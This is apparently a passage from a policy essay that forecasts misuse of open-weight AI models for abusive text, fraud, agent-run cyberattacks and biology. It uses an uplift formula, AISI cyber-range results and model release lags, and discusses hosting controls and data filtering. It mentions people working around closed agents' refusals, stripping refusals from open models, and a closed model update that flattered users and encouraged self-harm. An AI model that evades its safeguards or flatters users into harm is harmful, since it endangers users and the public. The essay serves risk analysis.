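| Cyberattacks by agents | Not yet, but much closer later | Yes | Fairly many, mostly criminals | Seldom until 2025, often now |
| Biological work by novices | No | No, unless remote laboratories become common | Very few | Usually |
| Biological work by experts | No, but somewhat closer later | Partly, since they have the skills and often a laboratory | Fewest of all | Usually, except for vetted users |

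The scores represent factors that multiply, so adding them up would be a mistake. If almost nobody attempts an attack, even making it very easy adds few successes. The scores also leave out severity, so biological misuse can matter more than fraud even though it has fewer of the features.

Abusive text has all four features, so it should resemble image misuse most closely. But anyone can write a cruel message without help, while few people could fake a convincing nude. An open text model therefore adds something mainly in tasks a person can't easily do, such as playing a child for hours as a companion chatbot or writing thousands of differently worded messages for one harasser. The explanation is weak here because the fourth feature covers what closed services refuse, but not how well people can already do the task themselves.

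### Agents and stricter refusals

Two things have changed for text since 2025. Agents now carry out some of the steps that used to separate a model's output from harm, and closed services refuse more. Combining the earlier formulas shows how the changes interact:

**uplift = r × (m1 × s1 − m0 × s0)**

Here r is the chance that closed services block the person, m is the chance of a usable output, and s is the chance that all remaining steps succeed. The 1 marks attempts with the open model, and the 0 attempts with older tools.

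Suppose a misuse attempt requires a usable output and then four more steps (all the figures are invented). With older tools, a person gets a usable output half the time, and each later step also works half the time, so about 3 per cent of attempts succeed. An open chatbot raises the chance of a usable output to 90 per cent but leaves the later steps to the user. An open agent has the same 90 per cent chance of producing a usable output, then carries out the four steps itself, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The table gives the uplift in percentage points.

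| | Closed services block 5% of attempts | Closed services block 60% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Open agent | 1.7 | 20 |

Either change alone makes the open model more than ten times as useful to an attacker, and the two together make it about 160 times as useful. Different figures would give different totals, but the effects of the two changes would still multiply.

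The forecast of a large rise could be wrong if people keep finding ways around closed agents' refusals, because r would then stay small. Skilled attackers would also gain less per attempt than this example suggests, since they already do the later steps well. An agent would mostly help them attack more targets at once.

### Forecasts that could fail

| Use | Forecast for the end of 2027 | What would support it | What would count against it |
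|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive text | Most abusive chatbot services that investigators examine run on adapted open models | Prosecutions or seized servers that identify the models | The services mostly run on closed models |
| Fraud | Gangs use open agents to hold many more conversations, and losses rise fastest in languages that few swindlers speak well | Open agents on seized computers, and an unusual rise in losses in those languages | Losses keep to their old trend, or gangs mostly use closed services |
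| Cyberattacks by agents | An open model beats AISI's hardest simulated network by 3 July 2027, and successful attacks rise, mostly on poorly maintained systems | A published test result, and incident reports that name open models | The best open models still fail the test, or attacks don't rise after one passes |
| Biological work by novices | In a repeat of Active Site's trial with an open model, fewer than 27 per cent of novices finish the core tasks | Few novices finish, as in 2025 | At least 27 per cent finish |
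| Biological work by experts | Trained biologists working outside their specialism do better in the laboratory with an open model than with the internet alone | A clear gain in a controlled trial | A trial big enough to detect a worthwhile gain finds none |

The forecast for fraud depends on how much labour agents save. A swindler can already write a good letter but has to answer every reply, whereas an agent could keep hundreds of conversations going. A closed provider can seldom recognise a scam from one message, but it might notice hundreds of similar conversations on one account and ban the account. An open model would therefore help a gang mainly by letting it avoid this monitoring. The comparison between languages is useful because fluent swindlers gain little from better prose, but it can't show whether the gangs used open or closed models.

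Specialists and forecasters had expected a share of 27 per cent in the 2025 trial. Reaching that share would mean that laboratory work was no longer much of a barrier, at least with the equipment and materials provided.

The forecast about experts is the hardest to check, because a lack of attacks would be almost no evidence either way and nobody seems to have published a trial that could settle the question.

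### When an open model might beat Zero Energy

AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the 32-step network that open models have attempted, and its builders did not plant an attack route through it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

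OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

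OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra around 18 November. Adding the lags AISI has measured to these dates gives a range for when an open model might match these models.

| Lag | Where AISI measured it | Counting from GPT-6 Astra | Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Best open model on short tasks, 2026 | 3 January 2027 | Mid-March 2027 |
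| 7 months | Best open model on the older network, 2026 | 3 April 2027 | Mid-June 2027 |
| 10 months | Upper end for open models of 2025 | 3 July 2027 | Mid-September 2027 |

Zero Energy is a network, so the four-month lag from short tasks is probably too short. GPT-6 Astra's date is a better starting point because it was the first model to succeed. It is therefore somewhat more likely than not that an open-weight model will complete Zero Energy at least once in 12 runs under the same conditions by 3 July 2027.

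Applying the same method to the previous jump gives it some support. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the older network, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open model would do the same between August and November. Kimi K3 did so in July, though in only one of ten attempts. GLM-5.3 provides a looser check. In late September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues wrote that there were now other models that could build complete attacks by themselves.

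However, AISI warns that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards. The latest jump was also large in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent. Neither solved any in the hardest group, so a model that beats Zero Energy can still fail against the best-protected systems.

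Lag figures also depend heavily on who chooses the tests. In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI ran a wider set of tests, some of them unpublished, and found a gap of about eight months. Epoch AI's latest comparison, which uses its index of general ability, gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Luck will also affect the result, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of success per run would still fail all 12 runs 28 per cent of the time. A narrow miss would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast. If an open model succeeds, repeating the attack will probably be cheap. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid about $6 a task with GLM-5.2 and $15 with Claude Opus 4.6.

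### What could delay it

The open models that are best at hacking are Chinese, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. If these export controls became harder to evade, Chinese developers might release new models less often.

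If a developer such as Moonshot released a model once a year instead of every six months (hypothetical intervals), the average wait for its next model would grow by about three months, even if each new model were as good as before. Other Chinese developers might have less severe chip shortages, so the forecast could still come true without Moonshot.

Stricter closed services might also slow the progress of open models. Developers can train a model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so the copied data would contain few answers to them. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at building exploits than at general tasks. If so, refusals give attackers more reason to use open models but also make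 those models less useful for attacks. GLM-5.3's success at building exploits a few weeks later shows that any such effect didn't hold back every Chinese developer for long.

Developers can also deliberately limit a model's abilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its next model's skill at writing working exploits and reduced it before the planned release of the weights. If other companies did the same, open models could match closed ones at programming and still trail them by a year at hacking. Someone could try to train the skill back in, but that would take more resources than removing refusals, and the attempt would be a useful test of how well this kind of safeguard lasts.

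These delays would matter little for abusive text or fraud, because the open models that people can already download write well enough for both.

### Servers instead of laptops

Stable Diffusion spread quickly partly because it ran on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes ten of them just to hold the weights. A hobbyist with a lot of ordinary memory might run it slowly at home, but a long attack needs thousands of steps at a reasonable speed.

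Most people who want to use the largest open models will therefore rent machines or pay a company to run the model for them. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips. These companies could become a point of control that never existed for image models. A company that runs the model for its customers sees every request and can refuse it, as a closed provider can. One that only rents out machines may know little more than who is paying, though it could check customers' identities and cut off those who attack others.

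Such controls would work only where hosting companies cooperate, and anyone can copy the weights to a country with laxer rules. Licence terms are unlikely to help much either. The newsletter article *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls Kimi K3's licence restrictive, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that such terms are hard to enforce. Their example is the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

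The history of nudify apps is also discouraging, because most people who make fake nudes don't run a model at home either. They use hosted services, many of which keep operating despite being easy to find. A criminal market in hosted attack agents could develop in the same way.

The control would also weaken as smaller models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year. A model of Kimi K3's ability would then fit on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory in about five and a half years. If the memory needed halved every six months instead, this would take less than three years.

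So far there is little sign of governments using hosting companies in this way. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed models does not yet seem to cover open ones.

### Where filtering training data might help

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that might stay with a model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments so far and finds that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can build a fairly durable safeguard. The effect doesn't last when developers filter out a narrow scientific topic or a simpler tendency, such as toxic language.

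This makes sense if a filter works by keeping the model from learning something difficult. A model trained on very little virology can't learn it from a few hundred examples, but a model that writes fluent English can already produce the words for an insult, so a little fine-tuning is enough to make it abusive. Stable Diffusion's filter probably had some effect because learning to draw realistic bodies takes many pictures.

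The safeguard would therefore be most useful for biology and would do almost nothing against abusive text and fraud. Hacking is harder to judge because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

The biology results are mixed as well. Filtering substantially cut models' knowledge of dangerous topics in some experiments, but OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss had little effect. Developers seldom say how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell whether the difference lies in the method or in how thoroughly they applied it. Computing power isn't the main obstacle, since one filter used less than 1 per cent of what training took, though it also removed many harmless documents. But an agent with a web browser could still look up what the filter removed, for example in a public paper.

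### Whether the image record carries over to text

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue that the misuse of open image models was foreseeable and that video models are now repeating the pattern. They conclude that developers who release capable open models without filtering the training data or adding other safeguards share responsibility for harm they could have reduced.

In their paper on open problems, Casper and his co-authors say they think text models could follow image models. They contrast two OpenAI releases to show why open weights matter. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

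The pattern is a good guide to whether people will adapt an open text model for abuse, which they already do, but not to how much harm will follow, because demand and physical obstacles vary so much between uses. For example, a developer could repeat every mistake Stability AI made and still add little to biological risk if nearly everyone who tried failed at the laboratory work.

Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse to date as evidence of safety, and propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe. The warning is sound for rare attacks but less convincing for common harms such as fraud, where a large effect would probably have left some trace by now, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

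Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put more weight on how people respond. They compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity, and argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit how quickly AI takes effect. They think policy should aim mainly for resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The two views are compatible, because one can think some open releases are dangerous and still put most effort into making attacks less damaging.

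Slow adoption doesn't affect everyone equally. A hospital needs budgets, approvals and testing before it can change its systems, while a ransomware gang needs none of these. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, calls that overstated, saying that a gang changes tactics in a week and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Delangue's point holds only for organisations that install such systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

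When Chismon wrote, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC blamed ready-made software for running attack agents, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell access to closed models without permission).

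The NCSC's account supports both sides. Open models appear to be helping real attackers, as Casper and his co-authors feared. But the agency also said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Agents are faster and more thorough than people and cost little to run, so the rise looks more like an increase in the number of attempts than in what each attempt can do. The agency did not say how much of the rise came from open models and how much from resold access to closed ones.

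The two views predict different things once an open model can beat a network like Zero Energy. If resilience and slow change dominate, successful attacks should rise mainly among organisations that neglected basic security, and level off as they catch up. If the image pattern carries over, attacks should rise within months of each capable release and reach well-run organisations too. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack by late 2028 would support the more worried view only if investigators could show that an open model had helped and that the operator had kept its systems up to date.
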